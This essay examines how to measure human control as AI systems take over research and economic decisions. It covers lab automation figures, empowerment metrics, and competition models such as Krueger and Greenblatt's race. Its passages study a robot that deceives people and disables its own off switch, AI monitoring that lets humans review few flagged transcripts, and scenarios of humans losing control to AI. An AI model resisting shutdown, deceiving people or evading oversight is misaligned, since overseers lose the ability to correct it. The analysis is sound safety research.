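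AI's reported share of the work is high at both Anthropic and OpenAI. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) attributes to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's production codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is probably an underestimate, because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour by mid-August. That is about 76% of all working time, although an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's.

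In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It builds on Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for automation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news report on the index, explains the levels:

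- At level 0, AI has no involvement.
- At level 3, AI "collaborates": it can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At level 4, AI "leads": it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At level 5, AI identifies the problem, works out what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person.

Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to rate Claude's role in its AI research and development. It found that Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It rated more than 90% of the work at "collaborates" or above, and none at level 5.

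When Claude "leads" a task, a person still writes the prompt, so Claude could lead 100% of the work while people chose the purpose of every task. For the direction share, the important change would be a move to level 5, where AI also identifies the problem.

Anthropic has also compared models with people at choosing the next step. It identified 129 points where its researchers took a detour in sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. It gave several Claude models only the work before each detour and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from the best model in November 2025 51% of the time, and from the best model in April 2026 64% of the time.

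Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the human choice had room for improvement. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. At these rates, a model would do better than the researchers overall only if the researchers' choices had room for improvement in more than two-thirds of cases. A better suggestion also has no effect unless someone follows it. At OpenAI, people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

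One experiment separates the setting of goals from everything else. Anthropic asked teams of Claude agents to investigate whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. (The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.)

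### Who sets the goals

The companies mostly offer statements about who sets research goals, not measurements. OpenAI writes that "People still set our research priorities", and that people judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It adds that high-level planning is a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. That fraction is weak evidence of human control, because dropping a project takes one sentence, while the code for it may run to thousands of lines.

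Data from other sciences have a similar weakness, because they count every session equally when one about what to study next could matter more than a hundred about charts. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions, and a Chinese news report on the study, IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, gives the breakdown. Scientists spend 7.1% of their time on ideas and hypotheses, but these make up only 4.2% of the sessions in Claude and 2.1% of those in Claude Code. Data analysis takes 27.6% of their time and makes up 48.1% of Claude Code sessions. Scientists therefore seem to delegate analysis more readily than ideas.

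The human share of direction need not fall as AI does more of the work. Suppose a team used to choose ten projects a year and do all the work. With AI, it chooses fifty a year and does only a tenth of the work, but it still sets every goal. Anthropic similarly describes its own staff as steering far more work than before.

The team could keep the right to set goals and still lose control of the research direction. It has less time for each project, and it may be choosing from a list that AI systems wrote, which gives those systems agenda control. Small diversions can also add up. If each of 20 steps had a 5% chance of diverting a project from its original aim without anyone noticing, about 64% of projects would be diverted at least once.

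How much control people keep by setting research goals depends on whether progress comes mainly from a few big choices or from many small ones. Anthropic argues that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It is responding to the objection that choosing problems matters most and that people still do it. If Anthropic is right, AI systems could determine much of what a laboratory discovers even while people set all the official goals. Anthropic also suspects that research judgement may be one more skill that models lack for a time and then acquire.

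People already see little of the work AI agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see around 50 of them. That may be enough to catch serious misbehaviour if the automatic checks are good, but it is too few for anyone to follow where the research is going.

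### Outside checks

When the companies report on themselves, they decide what to measure and what to publish. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that almost all evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who would monitor measures such as its index.

In the only detailed outside check so far, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and found that researchers used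 the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements. The latter finding supports the claim that people still direct the work, though METR's main estimate is about speed.

Readers cannot fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. His concern is reasonable, but it means the best evidence about who does AI research may stay secret as long as the research is competitive.

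### The missing figure for investment

These figures describe work inside laboratories, but most investment goes into things like factories, power stations and homes, so none of them gives *f* for the wider economy. Trammell and Ho discuss who should control capital but do not estimate how much new investment AI systems already direct. National accounts record how much companies invest and in what kinds of asset, but not whose judgement determined its purpose.

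Automated share trading is a poor substitute because it mostly moves existing assets between owners. It would be better to sample new projects and find out who proposed each one, what the alternatives were, and who could have changed it. The result would depend heavily on how the survey counted approvals. Suppose a company invests £100 million. Its staff devised projects worth £20 million, AI systems proposed another £70 million that managers approved, and AI systems chose the last £10 million themselves. Then *f* is 0.9 if approval counts as human direction and 0.2 if it does not. Starting from *x* = 1 with 30% renewal, the human-directed share after five years would be 92% or 33%.

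Computing power is easier to track. According to Mint, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. In the AI-driven part of that research, the share was about 12%. A series of such figures would show where research is heading, but not who chose the direction.

### The direction share under the four tests

The direction share handles ordinary delegation sensibly, because it counts someone who sets a goal and leaves the work to AI as directing that work. Cases where people tried to change the goal help show whether she could change it too. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other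 models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. People could therefore still redirect the research quickly. But the figures imply that total computing fell by only about 2%, so the restriction mostly moved resources to other models.

Like other flow measures, the direction share gives early warning but is noisy, since one very large data centre could dominate a country's figure for a year. Averaging over several years would reduce the noise but delay the warning.

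It is difficult to observe who controls research, and harder for investment. Companies know who proposed their projects but have commercial reasons to keep this private, and their records may not distinguish a manager's own idea from one she accepted.

The direction share can also be high when people have little real control, because a person can set a goal so broad that it excludes almost nothing. If a research director tells her AI systems to "improve the model", she has formally chosen the purpose of everything they do. An auditor could take 100 projects that the systems might plausibly pursue and count how many fit the stated goal. If 98 fit, the director has narrowed the field by only 0.03 bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. If she instead asks for fewer errors in advice about drug doses and only four fit, she has narrowed it by 4.6 bits. Even a specific goal doesn't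 prove that she influenced the research, because she may have taken it from an AI system's suggestion, or the systems may be unable or unwilling to pursue it.

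## Power as the range of goals people can reach

Shares of wealth, decisions, votes and investment all divide some total between people and AI systems. An alternative is to measure what people could bring about if they tried, whatever AI systems can do. A hospital director who leaves every purchase to an AI system loses none of this power as long as the hospital would buy something else if she asked. (Krueger has also suggested using measures of this kind to track disempowerment.)

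### Empowerment and POWER

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the best-known measure, empowerment, in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what the agent senses later. Channel capacity is the most information a channel can reliably carry. Here the actions are the signal and the later state of the world is what arrives:

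empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*′),

where *I*(*A*; *S*′) is the number of bits that the action *A* reveals about the later state *S*′. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions, so the measure describes potential influence and not what the agent actually does.

Suppose the director can get whichever of four scanners she asks for. When chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes she can reach, so hers is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the AI systems that search the market stop showing her two of the scanners, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, though her veto and her voting indices stay the same. If the hospital also delivers the wrong one of the remaining two 10% of the time, her empowerment drops to 0.53 bits.

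The result depends on which outcomes count as different. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines empowerment using a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future the agent seeks to control. If all four scanners lead to the same waiting times, the director has 2 bits of empowerment over equipment and none over waiting times.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures empowerment over a whole period, so that it can be compared with the number of bits needed to specify a goal. Picking out one of eight equally likely goals takes 3 bits, so someone with 2 bits of empowerment cannot reliably steer towards whichever one is chosen.

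Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from goals instead. They wanted to know whether most goals would give an AI agent a reason to seek power, so they needed a definition of power that did not depend on any one goal. Their measure, POWER, averages how well an agent could do across many possible goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

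For each goal, *R*(*s*) is the value of the present state, *V*(*s*) is the most value the agent can collect from that state on, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later periods less weight. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the value of the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per period.

Suppose the director's choice of scanner is permanent, and each scanner's value under each possible goal is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The best of four scanners is then worth 4/5 on average, the better of two is worth 2/3, and a single scanner is worth 1/2. POWER therefore falls by only a sixth when she goes from four options to two, while empowerment halves.

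POWER also includes control over intermediate steps. One director might pick this year's scanner and next year's separately, while another's first choice fixes the second. If each choice is between two models, both directors have 1 bit of empowerment over next year's equipment, but the first has more control. Turner and colleagues show that POWER ranks such cases correctly, and accept that someone could adjust empowerment to do the same.

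However, both measures assume that agents know how to use their options. In Turner and colleagues' lottery example, a buyer could pick the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win.

### Heitzig and Potham's score for one person

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed a metric that accounts for what people know. They propose it as an objective for AI systems, but it could also serve as a measure. A goal in their framework is an event that a person might want, such as the hospital having a particular scanner. For each goal, a model of the world predicts the probability *V* that she would bring it about if she wanted to. Her power in bits is

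power = log₂ (sum over goals of *V*^*ζ*),

where *ζ* is a number above 1, usually 2, that rewards reliability. If she can be sure of getting either of two scanners, she has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she can try for any of four but succeeds only half the time, she has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

The predictions allow for limited rationality. People act partly out of habit and otherwise choose noisily, so they are more likely to pick better options but not certain to. Suppose the director is 20 times as likely to pick the scanner she wants as any other given scanner. Her power is 1.6 bits with four scanners on the list and peaks at 2.4 bits with 19. With 100, she makes so many mistakes that it falls to 1.5 bits. Her empowerment with 100 scanners would be 6.6 bits, because that measure assumes she never picks wrongly.

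Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot that can do task A or task B, depending on which of two unlabelled buttons a person presses. If the robot tells her which button is which and commits to it, a fully rational person scores 1 bit. Without labels she can only guess, so she reaches each goal with probability one half and scores log₂(2 × (½)²) = −1 bit. She would score higher, at 0 bits, if the robot ignored her and always did A, because the outcome would be certain. Empowerment is 1 bit with or without labels. Many real controls are like the unlabelled buttons, such as a settings page that nobody understands or a right of appeal that claimants have never heard of.

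A person's chances of reaching a goal also depend on what other people do and on what she expects them to do. Accounting for this makes the score more realistic, but it can also reward deception. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one does, the cooperator's chance is 1/3 and the other person is certain to succeed. Each would cooperate only if they expected the other not to. A robot can therefore raise the combined score by deceiving each into thinking the other will not cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for spreading false beliefs, which seems necessary if anyone uses the score as a target.

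### Adding up across people, time and uncertainty

Their follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives the formulas from axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable measure should meet. For one person's power, the axioms include:

- Only the chances of reaching goals matter, not which goals they are.
- Adding a goal that she cannot reach changes nothing.
- Moving probability from a goal she is less likely to reach to one she is more likely to reach increases her power.
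- Power over unrelated parts of life adds up.

Together with a few more technical conditions, these leave only the logarithmic formula above, with *ζ* still to be chosen.

The axioms for a population treat everyone alike and require the total to rise whenever anyone's power does. Adding an all-powerful person must not change the total. The most important axiom is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, as long as the stronger person does not end up below the weaker. The resulting formula is

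total = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−*ξ* × power)),

where a larger *ξ* gives more protection to the weakest. With *ξ* = 1, two people who have 3 bits and 1 bit score 0.68 together. If one bit moves from the first to the second, both have 2 bits and the total rises to 1.

This is a very strong preference for equality, because a bit represents many more options for a powerful person than for a weak one. Someone with 10 bits can choose among 1,024 outcomes, while someone with 1 bit can choose between two. If one bit moves from the first person to the second, the first loses 512 options and the second gains two, yet the measure's total rises. Heitzig and Potham admit that some of their axioms may seem extreme, and defend them by appealing to the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

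This protection weakens as more people stand to gain. With *ξ* = 1, no gain to one other person who starts with 1 bit can make up for taking away someone's last bit, but two others each going from 1 bit to 2 would exactly offset the loss. To rule out such trades when a million others might gain, *ξ* would have to be about 20.

Similar formulas combine power over time and across uncertain futures, so steady power scores higher than alternating abundance and helplessness. If all the parameters are 1, a coin flip between no power and unlimited power is worth just 1 bit. A policy that will probably make everyone enormously capable, but might leave them with nothing, would therefore score badly.

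### Results in small test environments

Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 metric in a small grid world with a robot and one simulated human. A locked door separated the human from part of the grid, and only the robot could open it. The robot did not know where the human wanted to go and learned only to increase the human's power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that an AI system can learn to help someone without knowing their goal, at least in a tiny world where every open square counts as a possible goal. Because the experiment had only one human, it did not test the rules for combining several people's power.

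*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures how an assistant that helps one person affects a second person's empowerment. The experiments used 400 generated layouts of a 5-by-5 grid, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that learned to help only the user. Some assistants tried to maximise the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The paper compares the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

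The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. Both extremes come from the most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The rate was lowest when this assistant maximised the user's empowerment and highest when it pursued the user's inferred goal. In the layouts that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the assistant pursuing the inferred goal kept freezing the bystander near the user. Sometimes an assistant did harm by doing nothing, for example by leaving a bystander trapped in a corner that the user never needed to visit.

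These rates count any loss, however small, so they do not show how much bystanders lost. Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals.

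### Absolute power and the human share

People's power can rise while their share of all power falls. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls a separate part of the world. People can read the labels on some switches, but only the robot can read the rest. To increase people's power as fast as possible, the robot hands over the switches they can use and keeps the others, because handing over switches they can't use would only delay the next box.

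Suppose she starts with 20 switches and the robot with none, and each box contains four switches for her and six for the robot. After ten boxes they have 60 switches each. Her power has tripled from 20 bits to 60, but her share of the switches has halved from 100% to 50%, and it will keep falling towards 40%. She is disempowered relative to the robot, but not in absolute terms. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether a robot's growing power is a problem if human power grows with it.

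A person's score depends on a prediction of what the AI system will do, so it can be high only because the system is expected to leave her alone. If one of the robot's switches can cut the power to all of her switches, her 60 bits last only as long as that prediction holds. The human share would give some warning of this, which is a good reason to publish both figures.

A human share of 100% can also hide control by a few people. Suppose ten people live in a country where AI systems only carry out human orders. In one version, each person has 5 bits of power. In another, one person has 41 bits and the others have 1 bit each. Both versions have 50 bits and a human share of 100%, but Heitzig and Potham's total is 1.7 for the first and −2.2 for the second. The second version scores the same as one where everybody has about 1.15 bits. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, too, every assistant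 served a human, and another human bore the losses.

The metric does not always favour equal resources. If *m* units of computing power give someone *m*² bits and there is only one unit, the total is higher when one person gets all of it. With four units, an equal split gives a higher total.

The measure also does badly with power that people hold together. Suppose a million people vote yes or no, and each is equally likely to want either answer. Like the million shareholders who voted at random, each person has almost no power over the result. If a dictator decides instead, one person gains power and the rest lose the little they had. This lowers average power, adjusted for equality as in the ten-person example, by less than 0.003 bits. Heitzig and Potham mention that groups could also be scored, using goals their members might share. The voters together would then have the full bit, but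 someone would have to decide which groups to count.

### Dependence on goals and models

The score depends heavily on which goals are listed. If the director can be sure of getting whichever of two scanners she chooses, she has 1 bit. If an analyst lists one of those scanners in seven colours and she can choose the colour, she has eight reachable goals and 3 bits. POWER has the same weakness. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be shut down, shutdown gives an agent the most POWER possible. The 2026 paper suggests treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which removes the need for a list, but the model's designer must still decide how finely to divide the world. An analyst could also inflate the score by overestimating people's competence in the model.

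Nobody can compute any of these measures for a society. A model with only 40 yes-or-no facts has about 1.1 trillion possible states, and computing Heitzig and Potham's metric requires a prediction for every person and every goal. Even on a 5-by-5 grid, looking only three moves ahead, Yang and colleagues had to estimate empowerment by sampling. Heitzig and Potham plan to develop methods for larger models.

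An auditor may still be able to make a rough estimate by sampling goals, because the formula adds them up. Suppose a city publishes 1,000 things that residents might want from its AI-run services, such as moving a bus stop. The auditor picks 50 at random and asks residents to try to get them. If residents succeed in 10 cases and clearly could not in the other 40, the estimate is 200 reachable goals, or 7.6 bits, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6.6 to 8.4 bits. This test would cost a lot and disrupt services, and the auditor would not learn whether residents could reach several of these goals at once.

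### The range of goals under the four tests

These measures can distinguish delegation from loss better than a share can, because they count what people could still do. But they also count what people can do only with the AI system's help, so growing dependence on it may look like growing power. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI system plan for a small chance that it will stop working or turn against people. An auditor could calculate the score with and without the system. In the example of the two electricity grids, the countries might score equally with AI, but the one that had kept its trained operators would score much higher without it.

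A robot given this metric as its objective may disable its own off switch. In the 2026 paper's analysis, the robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. It usually leaves a pause button working. But in an example where the robot's help raises a person's baseline score from 90 to 100, it leaves the pause button working only if it expects her to press it in less than about one in eleven of the steps when she could.

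This measure can give early warning, because people may lose an option long before anyone wants to use it. But because it is logarithmic, large early losses look small. Going from 1,024 reachable goals to 512 lowers it by one bit, the same as going from two to one, so reports should also give the number of reachable goals.

The main weakness of this measure is that the range of goals people can reach is hard to observe. An auditor can count the options on a form, but cannot observe how likely an ordinary person is to find the right one, understand it and get what she asked for.

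An institution could raise its score only a little by creating rights that nobody can use, since an honest estimate gives them almost no weight. It could raise its score much more by choosing which goals to count. A ministry that lists 500 ways to personalise its website and only one way to challenge its decisions would report a high score, and could do so without listing anything false.

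## Models of human-led and AI-led groups in competition

A measure of influence describes the present, or what people could do from here. To study whether people keep their influence while competing with groups that delegate more to AI, researchers can use a delegation model, a formal or simulated account of people choosing how much to delegate. The simplest such model comes from an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. David Krueger, a co-author of *Position*, used it to answer Ryan Greenblatt, who doubted that people would lose power if AI systems reliably did what their owners intended.

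### Krueger's two teams

Two teams, A and B, each made up of people and AI systems, compete. Each starts with its people in charge and then decides whether they should stay in charge for the next week. Team A's people ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B's people ask for the same, but require that they be certain to stay in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives.

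Krueger predicts that group A survives but its people are no longer in power. A's AI can use every plan that B's AI can, plus plans that put the position of A's own people at risk. If even one of those extra plans is slightly better than all of B's, B disappears.

Krueger also describes how a team like A might lose control with an AI system that does what it is told. The system tells its owners that it can build a successor that will make them win but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. He expects people to accept. As an illustration, if they accepted seven such offers and each successor were a separate gamble, the chance that all seven were aligned would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Even a perfectly aligned system would leave B at a disadvantage, because B would have to spend time checking it while A released its own system unchecked.

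### Greenblatt's revised race

Greenblatt thought something like this model was reasonable, but he asked why both teams couldn't survive. He suggested looking at how much power B loses relative to A and whether that loss continues. He also asked what would happen if B's people dropped the strict condition and asked their AI to make *them* as powerful as possible in expectation.

In his version, A and B are AI companies at the start of a period of very rapid progress. A's only goal is for AI systems descended from its own to have power, while B wants its people to control as many resources as possible. Governments do nothing. To keep the result from depending on a tiny advantage, he starts B at a random point between three months behind A and three months ahead, with every point equally likely.

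If alignment is already solved, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does, while leaving the long-run use of the resources to B's people and spending a tiny fraction on keeping them alive. B then wins almost half the time. If alignment is not solved, B stops for a month to work on it, which Greenblatt guesses might give it a 50% chance of success. B now wins the race only if it started more than one month ahead, which covers two of the six months in the range:

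chance that B wins with its people in control = 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

This is a third of the 1/2 that B would have without the handicap. On the same numbers, A wins in two-thirds of cases, and in the remaining sixth B wins with AI that it has failed to align. Greenblatt's calculation therefore offers little reassurance about a world in which alignment is unsolved. He objects that this isn't gradual disempowerment as the paper describes it, because B's people lose control through a technical failure and A's people never cared about keeping it.

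In Krueger's model any handicap is fatal, but here the random lead means that a delay of *d* months leaves B with a (3 − *d*)/6 chance of winning the race. A one-day delay therefore lowers B's chance only from 50% to about 49.4%. A longer delay would give B more time for safety work but make it more likely to lose. If, for illustration, each month of work halved the chance of failure, B's best delay would be about 1.2 months, and its overall chance of success would still be only 17%.

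### Who spends the profits

Krueger and Greenblatt also disagree about what B is trying to keep. In Krueger's account, B wants its people to stay in charge. For Greenblatt, what matters is "who ultimately gets to spend the profits". If an AI system is very capable and really acts for its owner, he thinks the owner does better to let it make every decision than to ask it for advice. She no longer runs her company, but she can still choose how to spend its earnings.

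In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction between labour, the values directing it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour but the parents' values direct it. Carlsmith thinks human labour will be wildly uncompetitive in the long run, but human values might still compete if capable AI systems worked on their behalf. He finds this picture strange because it separates people's values from nearly everything they do.

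Greenblatt expects self-interest to keep the profits in human hands. Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their power, so they would ask AI advisers which arrangements threaten it and vote against those, without needing to coordinate. Krueger replies that asking for advice would be too slow. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for its people to reach an informed decision will lose to one that doesn't. He adds that leaders who care most about their own power may feel powerful while they hand over more and more decisions.

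Jan Kulveit doubted that leaders have so much individual control even now. In his view, a chief executive or prime minister largely serves the institution in return for status and money. He imagined a government's AI adviser warning an official about gradual disempowerment, then declining to help him reform the government because the AI's overseers would treat that as illegal.

Another participant compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One pays $5,000 for a human worker and $5,000 for five AI workers, while the other spends it all on ten AI workers. If the person does as much as one AI worker, the first company gets six units of work and the second gets ten, so investors will prefer the second. Greenblatt accepted that people might quickly lose their jobs, but job losses do not show that owners lose control.

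He is right about that example, because people could own both companies and spend the profits of either. Krueger's point about slow meetings is also weaker against a measure based on spending, since owners can receive dividends without attending meetings. Kulveit's objection is harder to answer, because an institution has to honour the right to spend, and an owner who understands little of what her company does may be unable to make the institution honour it.

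One critic of the paper answered this worry by pointing to existing companies. Shareholders mostly have little idea what their companies are doing, yet they receive much of the surplus and can spend it on art if they like. He expected this to continue under three conditions: AI systems do not lie egregiously to their creators, no powerful society gives AI systems strong property rights before they are fully aligned, and no hot global war breaks out. One of the paper's authors mostly agreed that these conditions matter, but expected the one about AI property rights to start failing first.

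Greenblatt claims only that *some* people would keep control. A participant worried that this could mean one to three people feeding everybody else, and Greenblatt agreed that the typical person should not find his view reassuring. The same participant asked whether the contest between companies would then repeat between countries, with a country that supports its citizens losing to one that spends only on power.

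Greenblatt's answer depends on how much it costs to support people. He estimates that feeding everyone would cost around 1% of the world's GDP, a share that would fall as AI grew the economy. The participant objected that maintaining today's standard of living would cost about 100% of present GDP. If the economy became 100 times larger and prices stayed the same, these costs would be 0.01% and 1% of output. But land and energy might become much more expensive, and even a 1% disadvantage could matter if it compounded.

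### One-time and recurring costs

Greenblatt thought that his main disagreement with Krueger was over whether keeping AI aligned has a perpetual cost or a one-time cost. Neither of them put a figure on the weekly cost in Krueger's model, so the numbers here are illustrations. Let both teams survive with equal power at first, and let *r* be B's power divided by A's. B's share of their combined power is then

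*r* / (1 + *r*).

If keeping its people in charge reduces B's power by 10% once, *r* falls to 0.9 and B's share falls to about 47%, where it stays. If B instead loses 1% relative to A every week, *r* is 0.99 raised to the number of weeks. B's share is higher than under the one-time loss for about ten weeks, but it falls to 37% after a year and 7% after five years.

| Time | One-time 10% loss | 1% loss every week | Weekly loss that starts at 1% and halves each year |
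|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| 5 years | 47% | 7% | 32% |
| 10 years | 47% | 0.5% | 32% |

In the last column, B pays a cost every week for ever but still keeps almost a third of the total. A recurring cost is ruinous only if it fails to shrink fast enough. (It has the same effect as the gap between growth rates that erodes an ownership share.)

Greenblatt expects the cost to shrink because AI systems trying to keep people in power would help align their successors. Krueger expects assurance to stay expensive even after researchers solve alignment. One participant, trying to describe Kulveit's position, suggested that alignment would be gradual, with people involved for decades, partly because some misalignment would appear only over long periods. Another replied that gradual progress can still be fast and might take only months or years.

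Companies could test this by giving each generation of models the same tasks with and without their usual human controls, and recording how much time and money the controls add. A penalty that fell from 10% to 5% to 2.5% over three generations would support Greenblatt, while one that stayed near 10% would support Krueger. The test would miss disadvantages that appear only in open competition, such as lost customers.

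Under Krueger's original rule, only the stronger team survives, so B would disappear after the first week whether it had lost 10% or 1%. A model with that rule gives the same result for a small, temporary disadvantage as for a permanent one.

### Winner-take-all competition and niches

Ecologists have a standard way to model when one competitor drives out another, the Lotka–Volterra equations. As an illustration, let *H* be the amount of human-led activity in an economy and *M* the amount of AI-led activity. Each has a capacity *K*, the level it would reach alone, and a growth rate *g*:

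d*H*/d*t* = *g*ₕ*H*(1 − (*H* + *aM*)/*K*ₕ)

d*M*/d*t* = *g*ₘ*M*(1 − (*M* + *bH*)/*K*ₘ).

*a* is the amount of human capacity that each unit of AI-led activity uses up, and *b* is the amount of AI capacity that each unit of human-led activity uses up. When both are 1, the two kinds of activity need exactly the same customers, land and energy. The kind with the larger capacity eventually takes everything, however small its lead, as in Krueger's model.

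But this result holds only when the overlap is almost complete. Suppose human-led activity has a capacity of 99 and AI-led activity has a capacity of 100. If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, human-led activity settles at about 47 and AI-led activity at about 57, so the human share is 45%. If both are 0.98, the human share is 25%. Human-led activity vanishes only if both are 0.99 or higher.

Exclusion can also be slow. With complete overlap and growth rates of 1 a year, the ratio of human-led to AI-led activity falls by about 1% a year, so it takes about 69 years to halve. Krueger's weekly elimination therefore fits a war or a race for a single prize better than it fits two companies in the same market.

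People might also keep a niche, a part of the economy or society in which human-led activity persists despite stronger AI-led competitors. Suppose human capacity is 1, AI capacity is 100, each unit of AI-led activity uses up 0.005 units of human capacity, and human-led activity has no effect on AI. AI-led activity grows to 100, and human-led activity settles at

1 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.5.

People keep half of their original activity, but that half is only about 0.5% of the total. If AI capacity rises to 200, nothing remains for human-led activity.

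| AI capacity | Human-led activity | Human share of the total | Does human-led activity survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 0.995 | 50% | Yes |
| 10 | 0.95 | 9% | Yes |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% | Yes |
| 190 | 0.05 | 0.03% | Yes |
| 200 | 0 | 0% | No |

A measure of survival stays the same from the first row to the fifth, so it provides no warning before the end. The human share has already fallen to 9% when human-led activity is only 5% below its original level. The warning time could also be short. If AI capacity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and human-led activity adjusts quickly, that activity takes about 6.6 years to fall by half and then disappears in the following year.

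The share has its own weakness, because it falls almost as much when the human niche is safe as when it is shrinking. If AI-led activity used up no human capacity, human-led activity would stay at 1 forever, but its share would still be only 1% when AI capacity reached 100. If half the niche were gone, the share would be 0.5%, which is only slightly lower. A statistical office would do well to publish the fraction of human capacity that AI-led activity has displaced, which is 0 in the first case and 50% in the second.

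Greenblatt's argument about cheap food supports a safe niche only if people can keep enough land and energy as the AI-led economy expands. One participant doubted that they could during the transition period, because the energy and land that a person needs could support much more valuable AI work. A law could keep *H* above a minimum by reserving resources for people, but someone would have to enforce it against groups that wanted those resources. People have no means of doing so in the equations, because human-led activity has no effect on AI.

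The equations also measure activity rather than influence, so they do not distinguish people who own and direct the other 99.5% of the economy from people who have no say over it.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Greenblatt's claim that B's AI can do whatever A's can is an instance of what the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence whose use can be decided later, such as money, which people can earn before they know what they want to buy.

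Suppose people control 99% of all resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. People could split into 99 groups, each with 1%, and have every group copy what the AI does. If the groups and the AI are otherwise alike, each should expect the same result, so people should end up with 99% of the influence. They might do better by acting together, but the argument doesn't require it.

The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a fixed total. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions only swaps their shares. The shares may also depend on a fact that nobody on the majority's side knows.

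Taylor proves the result by splitting the majority into as many groups as possible that are the same size as the opposing coalition. Each group independently uses the coalition's method of choosing actions. By symmetry, each group expects the same share as the coalition, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. With 99 such groups, the coalition can expect at most 1% of the total.

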